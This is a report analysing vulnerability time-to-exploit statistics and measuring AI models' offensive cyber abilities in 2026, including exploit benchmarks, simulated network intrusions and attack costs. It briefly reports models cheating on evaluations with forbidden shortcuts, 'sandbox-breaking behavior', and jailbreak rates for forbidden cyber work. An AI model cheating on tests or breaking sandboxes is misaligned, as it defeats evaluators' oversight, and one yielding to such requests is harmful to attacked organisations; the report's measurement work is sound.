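VulnCheck, the firm behind the larger catalogue of exploited flaws, counts from the publication of the CVE. Rapid7, another security firm, measures how long high-severity flaws take to enter CISA's catalogue. Zero Day Clock, a website whose supporters include several well-known security experts, combines the CISA and VulnCheck catalogues and calculates a figure for each year since 2018, according to its *Methodology*. The other figures in the table come from Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) and the two VulnCheck reports by Garrity.

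| Series | Interval measured | Flaws included | Results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandiant | Patch to first known attack | Exploited flaws disclosed in the period | Mean of 63 days (2018–19), 32 (2021–22), 5 (2023), −1 (2024), −7 (2025, estimated) |
| VulnCheck | CVE publication to first evidence of exploitation | 884 flaws of any age, first known to be exploited in 2025 | 28.96% exploited by publication day, up from 23.6% in 2024; median of 120 days in 2025 |
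| Rapid7 | Publication to entry in CISA's catalogue | Flaws published in the year with a severity score of 7 to 10 | Median of 8.5 days (2024) and 5.0 (2025); mean of 61.0 and 28.5 |
| Zero Day Clock | CVE publication to earliest date in its sources, usually a catalogue date | Exploited flaws, grouped by the year in the CVE number | Median of 771 days (2018), 68 (2021), 5.3 (2023), 0.5 (2024), 0 (2025) |

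All four series cover only flaws known to have been exploited, which are a small minority. A mean of five days therefore doesn't imply that a newly published flaw will probably be attacked within a week. Help Net Security reports that even among the 2023 flaws with public exploit code, Mandiant knew of no attacks on 72%.

The two VulnCheck-based medians for 2025, 120 days and zero, differ largely because of how they group flaws. Garrity includes every flaw first known to be exploited in 2025, so one published in 2015 adds a ten-year delay. Zero Day Clock would put that flaw in its 2015 group, which it doesn't publish. By the percentages given, the two counted similar numbers of flaws exploited by publication day in 2025, about 256 of VulnCheck's 884 (29%) and about 261 of Zero Day Clock's 483 (54%). For 2024 the counts are further apart, at roughly 180 and 300, so grouping can't explain every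 difference.

### Means, medians and mixed populations

A mean time to exploitation that includes zero-days can fall because zero-days make up a larger share of exploited flaws, even if attackers don't get faster. Suppose that attackers always exploit zero-days 30 days before the patch and n-days 60 days after it. Mandiant classed 62% of exploited flaws as zero-days in 2021–22 and 70% in 2023. With those shares, the mean would move from about 4 days after the patch to 3 days before it.

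An attack that follows the patch can't have a negative time to exploitation, so faster attacks on patched flaws can't by themselves push the mean below zero. Mandiant's negative figures for 2024 and 2025 depend on zero-days, including how long attackers used them unnoticed. In a sample of 100 flaws, one spying campaign that began 700 days before the patch would lower the mean by about seven days.

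Mandiant's 5-day mean for 2023 excludes 15 outliers. Including them raises the mean to 47 days, according to prog.world, which is higher than the 32 days for 2021–22. The apparent fall therefore depends partly on whether Mandiant treated outliers the same way in both periods.

A median is less sensitive to extreme values than a mean, but it can drop abruptly. If 48% of flaws have a time-to-exploit of zero or less, the median is one of the shortest delays among the remaining 52%. If that 48% rises just above 50%, the median falls to zero or less. This is roughly what happened to Zero Day Clock's median between 2023 and 2025, when the share of flaws exploited by publication day rose from 42% to 54%.

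### Catalogues that began in 2021

CISA's catalogue opened on 3 November 2021 with a backlog of older flaws. If an analyst treats the date a flaw was added as the date it was exploited, attackers seem to have taken years to exploit these older flaws.

Three hypothetical flaws are published on 1 July in 2018, 2019 and 2020. Attackers exploit each within a week, and all three enter the catalogue on its first day. The delays calculated from publication to catalogue entry are 1,221, 856 and 490 days, a fall of 60% in two years, although the true delay was never more than a week.

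Zero Day Clock has few exploitation dates for older flaws, so for those published before 2022 without a usable catalogue date, it uses the date of exploit code from another VulnCheck database. This avoids some of the implausibly long delays, but the figures for older flaws partly reflect when researchers published code, while those for newer flaws reflect when somebody reported an attack. The fall in the median from 771 days for 2018 to 68 for 2021 is therefore weak evidence that attackers got faster.

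Rapid7 also uses CISA's date of entry. Rapid7's median interval fell by three and a half days, which could mean that attackers moved faster, that investigators noticed sooner or that CISA processed the evidence more quickly.

### Late CVE dates

Late CVE records cause the opposite error by making exploitation look too early. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) uses VulnCheck's 28.96% figure in its headline as the share of flaws attacked before disclosure. But Garrity explains in the article that vendors had announced some of these flaws in advisories before the attacks and that the CVEs came afterwards, which means those flaws were n-days.

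VulnCheck itself issued the CVEs for 81 of the 884 flaws, some of them in cameras whose makers rarely publish such records. When a security firm issues a CVE because it has noticed attacks, the attacks come before publication. If all 81 were exploited by publication day, removing them would lower the share from 29% to about 22%. That is an extreme assumption, and the 2024 figure of 23.6% may include similar cases, but the possible error is larger than the increase between the two years.

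### Recent flaws and right-censoring

Time-to-exploit data are right-censored, meaning that observation ends before some flaws have been exploited. The longest delays are therefore missing from the newest data. For example, a flaw published last month can't yet have a time-to-exploit of two years.

Suppose attackers exploit all the flaws in two groups of 100 on the same schedule, 40 within 30 days of publication and 60 after one to three years. An analyst who looks at the older group five years after publication sees all 100 attacks and finds a median delay of more than a year. The newer group was published only six months ago, so the analyst sees just the 40 early attacks and finds a median under 30 days. If the early attacks took 10 days on average and the late ones two years, the mean would appear to fall from 442 days to 10.

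In both groups, 40 flaws are exploited within 30 days of disclosure. If each group came from 10,000 published flaws, that is 0.4%. Measuring over a fixed window therefore avoids the problem, as long as every flaw has been public for at least that long and evidence of the attacks has had time to surface.

Zero Day Clock's yearly table shows how much censoring can matter. The last two columns below come from multiplying the original totals by the share exploited on or before publication day.

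| Year in CVE number | Exploited flaws | Median delay in days | Exploited by publication day | Exploited later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 273 | 771 | 52 | 221 |
| 2019 | 295 | 485 | 65 | 230 |
| 2020 | 359 | 231 | 83 | 276 |
| 2021 | 486 | 68 | 151 | 335 |
| 2022 | 450 | 68 | 153 | 297 |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 | 212 | 293 |
| 2024 | 620 | 0.5 | 298 | 322 |
| 2025 | 483 | 0.0 | 261 | 222 |

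The share of exploited flaws that attackers used by publication day rose from 48% for 2024 to 54% for 2025, but their number fell from 298 to 261. The share rose only because the number exploited later fell even more, from 322 to 222. These figures were checked in May 2026, when some of the 2025 flaws had been public for less than five months. If the number exploited later eventually reaches 322, as for 2024, the 2025 share will fall to about 45%, below the 2024 share.

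Before 2025, the number of vulnerabilities exploited on or before the day they were published rose almost sixfold, while the number exploited later changed much less. Censoring can't explain that rise, but better detection and late CVE dates might.

Rapid7's comparison may have the same weakness. When its report came out in March 2026, flaws from 2024 had been public for about a year longer than those from 2025. If Rapid7 followed both groups until then, it could record longer delays for the 2024 group, which would explain some of the fall in the mean from 61.0 to 28.5 days.

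Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They often use the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Przymus and colleagues apply to how long flaws remain in software projects. For exploitation, the estimated probability that a flaw is still unexploited at time *t* is

*S*(*t*) = the product, over all times *tᵢ* up to *t*, of (1 − *dᵢ*/*nᵢ*)

Here *dᵢ* is the number of flaws first exploited at time *tᵢ*, and *nᵢ* is the number still unexploited and under observation just before then. A flaw published a month ago counts towards *nᵢ* for its first month and then drops out, so its short history doesn't distort the result. The calculation has to include flaws that nobody has exploited, which make up about 98% or 99% of the total, so the curve never falls to one half and there is no median. The share exploited within 30 or 90 days is more useful.

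Garrity's mid-2026 report comes close to this approach. It groups exploited flaws by publication date and marks the periods that are still incomplete. Garrity counts 196 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication for 2024 and 194 for 2025, so on this measure attackers didn't speed up between the two years.

### The dispute over Zero Day Clock

Brian Martin, who blogs as Jericho and works on the commercial vulnerability database VulnDB, criticised the website in a post titled *Zero Day Clock*. He likes the idea of the project but thinks its chart mostly shows skewed data.

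Martin noticed that one page of the site defined its measure as the time from CVE disclosure to confirmed exploitation, and another as the time from public disclosure to an available exploit. The two definitions start and end at different events. He also objected to using CVE dates, because the CVE system doesn't record when a flaw first became public. His extreme example is a flaw in the mail program Sendmail that became public in 1983 and has a CVE number from 1999. He added that few people kept systematic records of exploitation in 2018, so the early years of the chart can't be compared with the later ones.

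These errors can cause ordinary flaws to be counted as zero-days. By Martin's count, Zero Day Clock showed 320 zero-days for 2024 and VulnDB only 89, although VulnDB lists more exploited flaws overall. Google's analysts counted 78 for that year in *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026). They include only flaws that attackers exploited before a patch was public, while Zero Day Clock includes every flaw with a recorded delay of zero or less. Because the VulnDB and Google counts are so close, most of the 230 or so additional flaws on Zero Day Clock were probably not zero-days in the strict sense.

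Martin works for a competitor, and outsiders can't check VulnDB's count without paying for access. He also admits that his suspicion about the chart is nearly impossible to prove without the site's raw data.

Zero Day Clock's published method has changed. An early version took the earliest date from any of its exploit sources, including demonstration code on GitHub, and set negative delays to zero before calculating medians. The version checked in May 2026 includes only flaws with confirmed exploitation and keeps most negative delays, but drops those below minus 180 days as probable errors. This resolves much of the confusion about definitions, but the method still uses the CVE's publication date as the date of disclosure and the date a flaw entered CISA's catalogue as a date of exploitation, so Martin's main objections remain.

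The makers say an independent agent audited the results. The audit confirmed that the published rules produce the published numbers, but it didn't test whether the dates were right. It also checked how closely a prediction curve fits the data. The early version of the method used an exponential decay curve, and Martin questions a forecast on the site that the average will reach one minute in 2028. Even a curve that fits the yearly medians almost perfectly can give a bad forecast if those medians fell partly because of the way the catalogues grew.

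### Tracing each date to its source

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy rebuilt their timelines from open data in November 2026, recording each date's source and what it described. Of the 3,758 exploited flaws in their data, 98% had a disclosure date, but only 15.7% had a dated patch.

Most of the exploitation dates (2,401) were the dates of catalogue entries, not attacks, because the entry was the earliest evidence of exploitation. Only 875 came from direct observation, nearly always by a honeypot. More than a quarter of all the exploitation dates (1,041) fell on days when a catalogue added or imported a large batch of entries.

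Small mistakes in the sources had large effects on the counts. In the first version of the data, one program had recorded the publication of exploit code as exploitation, which affected 40% of the dates. After the researchers corrected this, the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86. Another catalogue had filled in missing dates with the moment the CVE was published. If the researchers had accepted those dates, the final count of flaws exploited before disclosure would have been 157 instead of 69. Most of the additional flaws would have been counted because their recorded exploitation came a fraction of a second before disclosure.

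After batch entries were removed, there were 2,389 cases in which evidence of exploitation came after disclosure, with a median gap of 298 days. This is probably far too long, since many of the dates record when a catalogue listed the flaw. The results also depend heavily on the source used. The study's median for exploit code was 610 days after disclosure, while Householder and colleagues had found a median of two days.

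The researchers could identify only 59 flaws whose first dated patch came after the first evidence of exploitation. The median delay was 7.6 days. The typical time without protection may have been longer, because attacks may have begun before the catalogue entry, or shorter, because a patch may have existed before the first one with a date. Nobody knows which error is larger. The study is therefore better evidence of what the public record lacks than of how fast attackers are. The researchers recommend that catalogues publish the date of the first observed attack separately from the date of listing, which would remove much of the uncertainty and take little effort.

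### Which part of the acceleration is real

The best evidence that attackers got faster predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so AI can hardly have caused the change. Rapid7 (2023) studied 50 notable flaws from 2022 and found that attackers exploited 56% within seven days of disclosure. The increases it reports imply about 50% for 2021 and 30% for 2020. The median time to exploitation in 2022 was one day. Rapid7 chose these flaws for their importance, so the results don't describe exploited flaws in general.

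The number of zero-days also jumped early. *Zero Tolerance* (Sadowski, 2022) counted 80 in 2021, more than double the previous record from 2019. Charrier and colleagues report that the annual total has since stayed between 60 and 100, with 100 in 2023 and 90 in 2025. Better detection may account for some of the jump. Google (2023) warns that security improvements and setbacks can each raise or lower such counts, so a higher total doesn't necessarily mean that attackers were more active.

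It is harder to say what happened in 2023. Mandiant's mean and Zero Day Clock's median both fell to about five days. The zero-day share rose in other data too. Schneier's *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* quotes a joint advisory by the Five Eyes intelligence partners, which found that most of the flaws attackers used most often in 2023 had started as zero-days, compared with less than half in 2022. Attackers probably relied more on zero-days that year, but attacks on patched flaws may also have become quicker. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* reports that attackers exploited 56% of the 2023 n-days within a month of the patch, and that in earlier years at least a quarter of first attacks came after more than six months. However, Mandiant published the 2023 analysis in October 2024, when flaws from December 2023 were only ten months old, so it missed some late attacks.

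The evidence that exploitation sped up further between 2024 and 2025 is weak. VulnCheck found its timing highly consistent across the two years, and its count of flaws exploited within 31 days was flat. The main contrary evidence is Rapid7's count of exploited high-severity flaws, which rose from 71 to 146, an increase that censoring can't explain. However, Rapid7's series starts at only 7 for 2022, a year for which Zero Day Clock lists 450 exploited flaws of all severities, so much of the growth probably reflects what Rapid7's data cover.

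Rapid7 also reports that severe flaws no longer stay unexploited for long. It cites a fall from 338 to 65 in the number of flaws that had no known exploitation even though a public forecasting system rated them at least 70% likely to be exploited. But the number of exploited flaws rose by only 75, so most of the fall of 273 must have another cause. Lower scores are one possibility, since the average score fell that year.

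Rapid7 attributes part of the acceleration to AI and part to the trade in stolen access, without measuring either. Mandiant saw attackers using AI in 2025, but Kutscher writes that the firm doesn't regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

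## What AI systems can do in finding and exploiting flaws

AI models can now find flaws, develop exploits for them and carry out whole attacks on test networks. An attacker can find a flaw and develop an exploit once and use it against many targets, but most of the work of carrying out an attack must be repeated for each target. The evidence that models improved sharply in 2026 is much stronger for developing exploits and carrying out whole attacks than for finding flaws. Mandiant did not blame AI for the breaches of 2025, but that year's models were much weaker than today's.

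### From fuzzing to Mythos

Software could find flaws automatically long before language models existed. Since the late 1980s researchers have used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of random or distorted inputs and records the crashes. Fuzzing is cheap to run, but people have to work out which crashes matter, and some parts of the program go untested. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest for systems that found and patched flaws without human help. In a second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, teams combined such tools with language models. In the final in August 2025, the teams' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average task cost about $152.

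On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public because of its hacking ability. Instead, Anthropic gave it to selected organisations to secure their own software through Project Glasswing, which offered up to $100 million in usage credits. About 200 organisations had access before June, according to SC Media's *Mythos level Fable model released to public*.

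In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version that blocks cybersecurity requests or passes them to a weaker model. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, date from 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Organisations that do defensive work can apply to use Mythos. The public's use of the model therefore depends on a filter, which Anthropic has adjusted. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, though Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before.

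### Finding flaws

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the most careful review of the public evidence on Mythos Preview, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch found no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that still distinguished the best models, so it relied mostly on reports from Glasswing's members.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as an elite security researcher, although the model found no new kinds of flaw. Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found 271 flaws in Firefox, some up to 20 years old. The security firm Palo Alto Networks said that the newest models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

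But none of these companies ran a controlled comparison. Disclosures of serious flaws rose steeply after April, but so did spending on the search for them, and Epoch could not separate the effect of better models from that of more spending. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for an equally thorough search. The startup AISLE claims that even some small models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it unprompted in a large program, so this only partly supports the view that earlier models could have found many of these flaws.

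The hardest known test was curl, a code library for transferring data and one of the most heavily audited programs in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview reported five flaws, but only one was real, and it was low-severity. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than earlier tools. Epoch takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found nearly everything Mythos Preview could. Curl may also have had few flaws left to find.

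Four out of five reports were wrong, but curl's maintainers still remarked on how few false positives there were, and the internet company Cloudflare had the same impression. Epoch suggests this is partly because Mythos Preview can often build an exploit to check that a suspected flaw is real. It is also better than earlier models at judging how serious a flaw is. Epoch concludes that the advance in discovery may be mainly that people spend less time sorting reports.

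Later models have continued to find new flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests by Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI. The firm gave the model 226 objectives on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Some could be met using known flaws, and others required finding new ones. GPT-6 Astra met 86 objectives, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, met 34. Astra found several previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed, including one in a widely used database program that would let an attacker on the same network run commands on the server.

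Irregular had sorted the objectives by expected difficulty, but Sol's success rate was nearly the same on easy (14%), medium (15%) and hard (17%) ones. Astra did better on the hard objectives (39%) than on the medium ones (30%). Human estimates of difficulty are therefore a poor guide to which systems a model can break. Neither model achieved any objective in the top "Elite" group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

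### Turning flaws into exploits

Progress is easier to measure in exploiting known flaws than in finding new ones, because an exploit either works or it doesn't. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

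Sceptics had argued that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Epoch says this is partly because some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was indeed close to GPT-5.5. Many of the first comparisons also used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

Exercises at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, illustrate the second problem. In each one, a model has to break into a test system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete an expert-level exercise before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Digital Today gives 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5, a difference too small to rank them. GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to solve one task that might take a human expert 12 hours.

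Harder benchmarks are also becoming too easy for AI models. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in the component of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. In July the most capable models achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code, on about 20 of the 41. GPT-6 Astra later got a perfect score, SecurityWeek reports. On a newer set of flaws from June to August 2026, it scored only 39.0%, though that was more than three times the 11.5% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's figures in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have seen exploits for the older flaws in its training data, or the newer flaws may be harder. Either way, 39% is a better guide to how it would perform on a newly published flaw.

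Another benchmark, ExploitGym, covers 898 flaws and gives no credit for partial success. In the same table, GPT-6 Astra scores 42.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 30.4%, Sol 30.3% and Claude Opus 5 22.0%. The benchmark's developers told Epoch that only about 60–70% of the flaws allow a full exploit, so Astra achieved about two thirds of the maximum possible score, though with the usual protections switched off.

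### Running a whole attack

An intruder has to get from the first compromised machine to the valuable ones, which can take dozens of steps. AISI tests how well AI models do this in simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step route that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second range, modelled on an industrial site, in 3 of 10 attempts.

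The range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them. The range's designers had also planted the route for the model to find.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It had stronger security and no planted attack route. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports a median time of 15.4 hours over 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours over 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive had expected the range to remain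 unsolved for much longer.

The result also has limits. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI tested only OpenAI's models, so the result does not show how Claude Fable 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4 would compare.

The lack of a security team may be the most important difference between the test range and a real company's network. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor, Sol, at almost everything except evasion, where it succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%. If a company noticed an intruder in the first hour and cut off the affected machines, the model would not have 15 hours to finish. But many small firms have nobody who would notice, so a range without defenders is fairly realistic for them.

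An AI attacker may also benefit from earlier break-ins. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model that built on another model's progress against the same target, which saved time and money. An organisation that doesn't fully clean up after an attack could therefore make the next one cheaper.

Some scores need a closer look because models cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models AISI tested sometimes used shortcuts or forbidden actions, in 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview and up to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. This wouldn't matter to an attacker, but an evaluator has to check that a model solved the task it was given.

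### What the work costs

AI models are usually priced by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. The costs below come from Constantin; from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a comparison of open and closed models by the AI Security Institute (AISI); and from Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*.

| Work | Model | Cost |
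| --- | --- | --- |
| One success on a web security exercise | Leading models | $1–10 |
| One short task that both models always solve | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| The same | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| One attempt at The Last Ones, up to 100 million tokens | Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | about $85 |
| The same | GLM-5.2 | about $46 |
| The same | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |
| Zero Energy, median successful run | GPT-6 Astra | $429 |
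| The same | GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 |

The web exercises cost 2 to 2.5 times as much when Irregular gave the model a whole domain to search instead of a specific target. This suggests an attacker who already has a list of vulnerable machines from a scan can also spend less on AI.

None of these figures compares people and a model on the same job, so any estimate of the saving needs assumptions. Suppose one attempt to write an exploit costs $85 to $429, like the long runs in the table, and 42% of attempts succeed, as on ExploitGym. A working exploit then costs about $200 to $1,000 in computing. Two hours of checking by an expert at $100 an hour bring the total to about $400 to $1,200. An expert who needed two weeks to write the exploit would cost $8,000 at the same rate, or about 7 to 20 times as much.

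With a saving of that size, the $100,000 exploit in the earlier break-even example would cost $5,000 to $15,000. The attacker would then need 500 to 1,500 targets to break even, instead of 10,000.

For finding flaws, the cost of checking matters more. If *S* is the cost of searching per real flaw, *h* the cost of checking one report and *p* the share of reports that are correct, then

cost per validated flaw = *S* + *h*/*p*

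Suppose a human researcher takes 40 hours to find and confirm a flaw, at a cost of $4,000. Palo Alto Networks' claim of a year's work in three weeks implies a speed-up of about 17 times. If the cost of searching falls as much as the time, *S* is about $235. If checking a report takes three hours, or $300, and only one report in five is correct, as with curl, a validated flaw costs about $1,700, less than half the original cost. If nine in ten are correct, it costs about $570, a seventh of the original cost. In both cases, most of the remaining cost is human checking, so a model that makes fewer mistakes can save more money than one that searches faster.

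Defenders have to check whether a reported flaw is real, whether an attacker could reach it, how serious it is, and whether someone has already reported it. Attackers can skip much of this. If an exploit works on a test machine, they don't need to know how a maintainer would rate the flaw.

AI also lowers the marginal cost of attacks that used to need a skilled operator for each victim. If GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per attempt applied to real companies and only one attempt in ten succeeded, each break-in would cost an average of $1,680 in computing. That is far too much to spend on breaking into a home computer but very little compared with the ransom a company might pay, although the attacker would still have to collect it.

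Prices are also falling. The June version of Fable cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Anthropic charges $8 and $40 for the November version.

### How soon everyone has it

The strongest models are closed, so users can reach them only through the developer, which can block requests and ban customers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. The developer can't withdraw it, and users can often remove its safeguards. The delay between a closed model and an open-weight one of similar ability is therefore roughly how long defenders have before a capability becomes generally available.

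AISI found that the best open models it tested in mid-2026 were 4 to 7 months behind closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6, released in February, on short tasks. On the simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, came closer. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it jointly. It averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones and finished in 1 of 10 attempts (CAISI, 2026), which is about the level of Opus 4.6, a model five months older. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the weights.

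Kimi K3 was much further behind at developing exploits. It failed to gain full control through any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, while the leading models did so with about half. Counting partial progress, it scored 32%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Mythos Preview had also made its clearest advance in exploit development, so open models seem to have caught up faster on the older skills.

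With a delay of 4 to 7 months, open models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. Kimi K3's results in July gave little sign that open models were about to match Mythos Preview's exploits. With the same delay, they would match GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, between March and June 2027. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps.

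But criminals don't have to wait for an equally capable open model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of attempts to talk it into forbidden cyber work, up from 59% for Sol, so about one attempt in twelve still succeeds. Weaker models are useful too. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) links the spread of AI-assisted attacks partly to cheap open models and illegal resale of access to closed ones.

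### A break in the trend or more money

AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which raises yearly growth from less than threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a new trend, partly because its tests were too easy. Only six tasks were longer than eight hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

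One reading of 2026 is that models improved faster than expected. If so, a new model should exploit flaws that an older one can't on the same budget, and discoveries should stay high after Glasswing's credits run out. The other reading is that models improved at about the expected rate while companies spent far more on using them. In that case, an older model with Glasswing's budget would have found most of the same flaws, and discoveries should drop once the money or the stock of old flaws runs out.

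For exploits, the evidence favours a break in the trend. AISI gave every model the same limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and the jump still appeared, so higher token use per task can't explain it. A one-off jump also looks less likely now that GPT-6 Astra has solved a cyber range that its predecessor failed every time. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability* (NCSC, 2026) describes a change in what models can do, not in exploitation.

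The question is still open for finding flaws. Someone could help settle it by running an older model and a new one on the same code with the same budget, then counting the real flaws each finds.

How soon attackers can do the same depends partly on whether the flaws were found mainly because of money or because of the models. If it was money, most criminals are limited by their budgets, since they won't be given $100 million in credits, and states are the main concern. If it was the models, attackers are limited mostly by access, and an open model of the same quality would remove that limit for all of them at once.

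## Exploitation in 2026, after AI-found flaws multiplied

Monthly disclosures of new flaws doubled between January and August 2026. If attackers had exploited the additional flaws as often as earlier ones, the number of exploited flaws would have doubled too. Google's analysts found that this number rose almost as steeply as disclosures. VulnCheck found a small increase, and Mosk found none at the companies with early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The three counted different flaws over different months, which explains much of the disagreement.

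### Google's count

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. The exploited flaws known to Google rose about 70%, from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, puts the rise at almost 100%, probably by comparing January with August instead of the two averages.

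Zero-days rose only from an average of 8 a month to 11, and much of that increase came in August, when there were 22. The other seven months must have averaged 9 or 10. Google's monthly figures end in August, so they don't show whether the jump lasted.

Google attributes most of the growth to n-days. Subtracting zero-days from the total gives two or three exploited n-days a month in 2025 and about seven in 2026. This split is uncertain, because Google's annual review counted 90 zero-days for 2025, or 7.5 a month. With that figure, n-days account for about half of the growth.

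Flaws that Google rates as high-risk rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, but they still make up only about 3% of disclosures. A few vendors contributed heavily to total disclosures. In Mosk's data, Oracle disclosed 28 flaws a month before April and 719 a month from June to September.

### VulnCheck's count

Garrity counted 495 flaws first known to be exploited in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of new CVEs rose by 45%. The full distribution of delays between publication and the first evidence of exploitation does not suggest that attackers became much faster, although the median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80.

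| Delay after publication | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (exploited by publication day) | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |
| All exploited flaws | 884 | 495 |

The share exploited by the end of the first month barely changed, from 38% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. The median fell because flaws between one month and one year old replaced older ones. That could happen even if no attacker got faster, because the recent growth in disclosures has left many more new flaws to exploit.

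Garrity puts the number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication at about 200 for the first half of 2026, close to the 194 for 2025. The 194 must also cover a half-year, because the table above gives 336 for all of 2025. Early exploitation was therefore flat rather than doubled.

However, attackers began to exploit more flaws between 1 and 31 days after publication. There were 80 such flaws in all of 2025 and 75 in only six months of 2026, almost twice the rate. This agrees with Google's finding that n-days are driving the increase. Part of the change may be an artefact, because a flaw moves from the first row of the table to the second if its CVE appears a few days earlier. But the first row shrank by only 12 flaws per half-year, while the second grew by 35.

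### Reconciling the counts

The shares in the last column are approximate. They assume 48,150 new CVEs in 2025, about 35,000 in the first half of 2026 (derived from VulnCheck's ratio of exploited to new flaws) and about 57,000 by the end of August. The percentage in Mosk's row comes from the study itself.

| Count | Flaws included | Before | In 2026 | Share of disclosed flaws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
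| Google, all exploited flaws | Disclosed and exploited within the period | 10.5 a month (2025) | 18 a month (January–August) | 0.26%, then 0.25% |
| Google, zero-days | Exploited before a patch was public | 8 a month (2025) | 11 a month (January–August) | 0.20%, then 0.15% |
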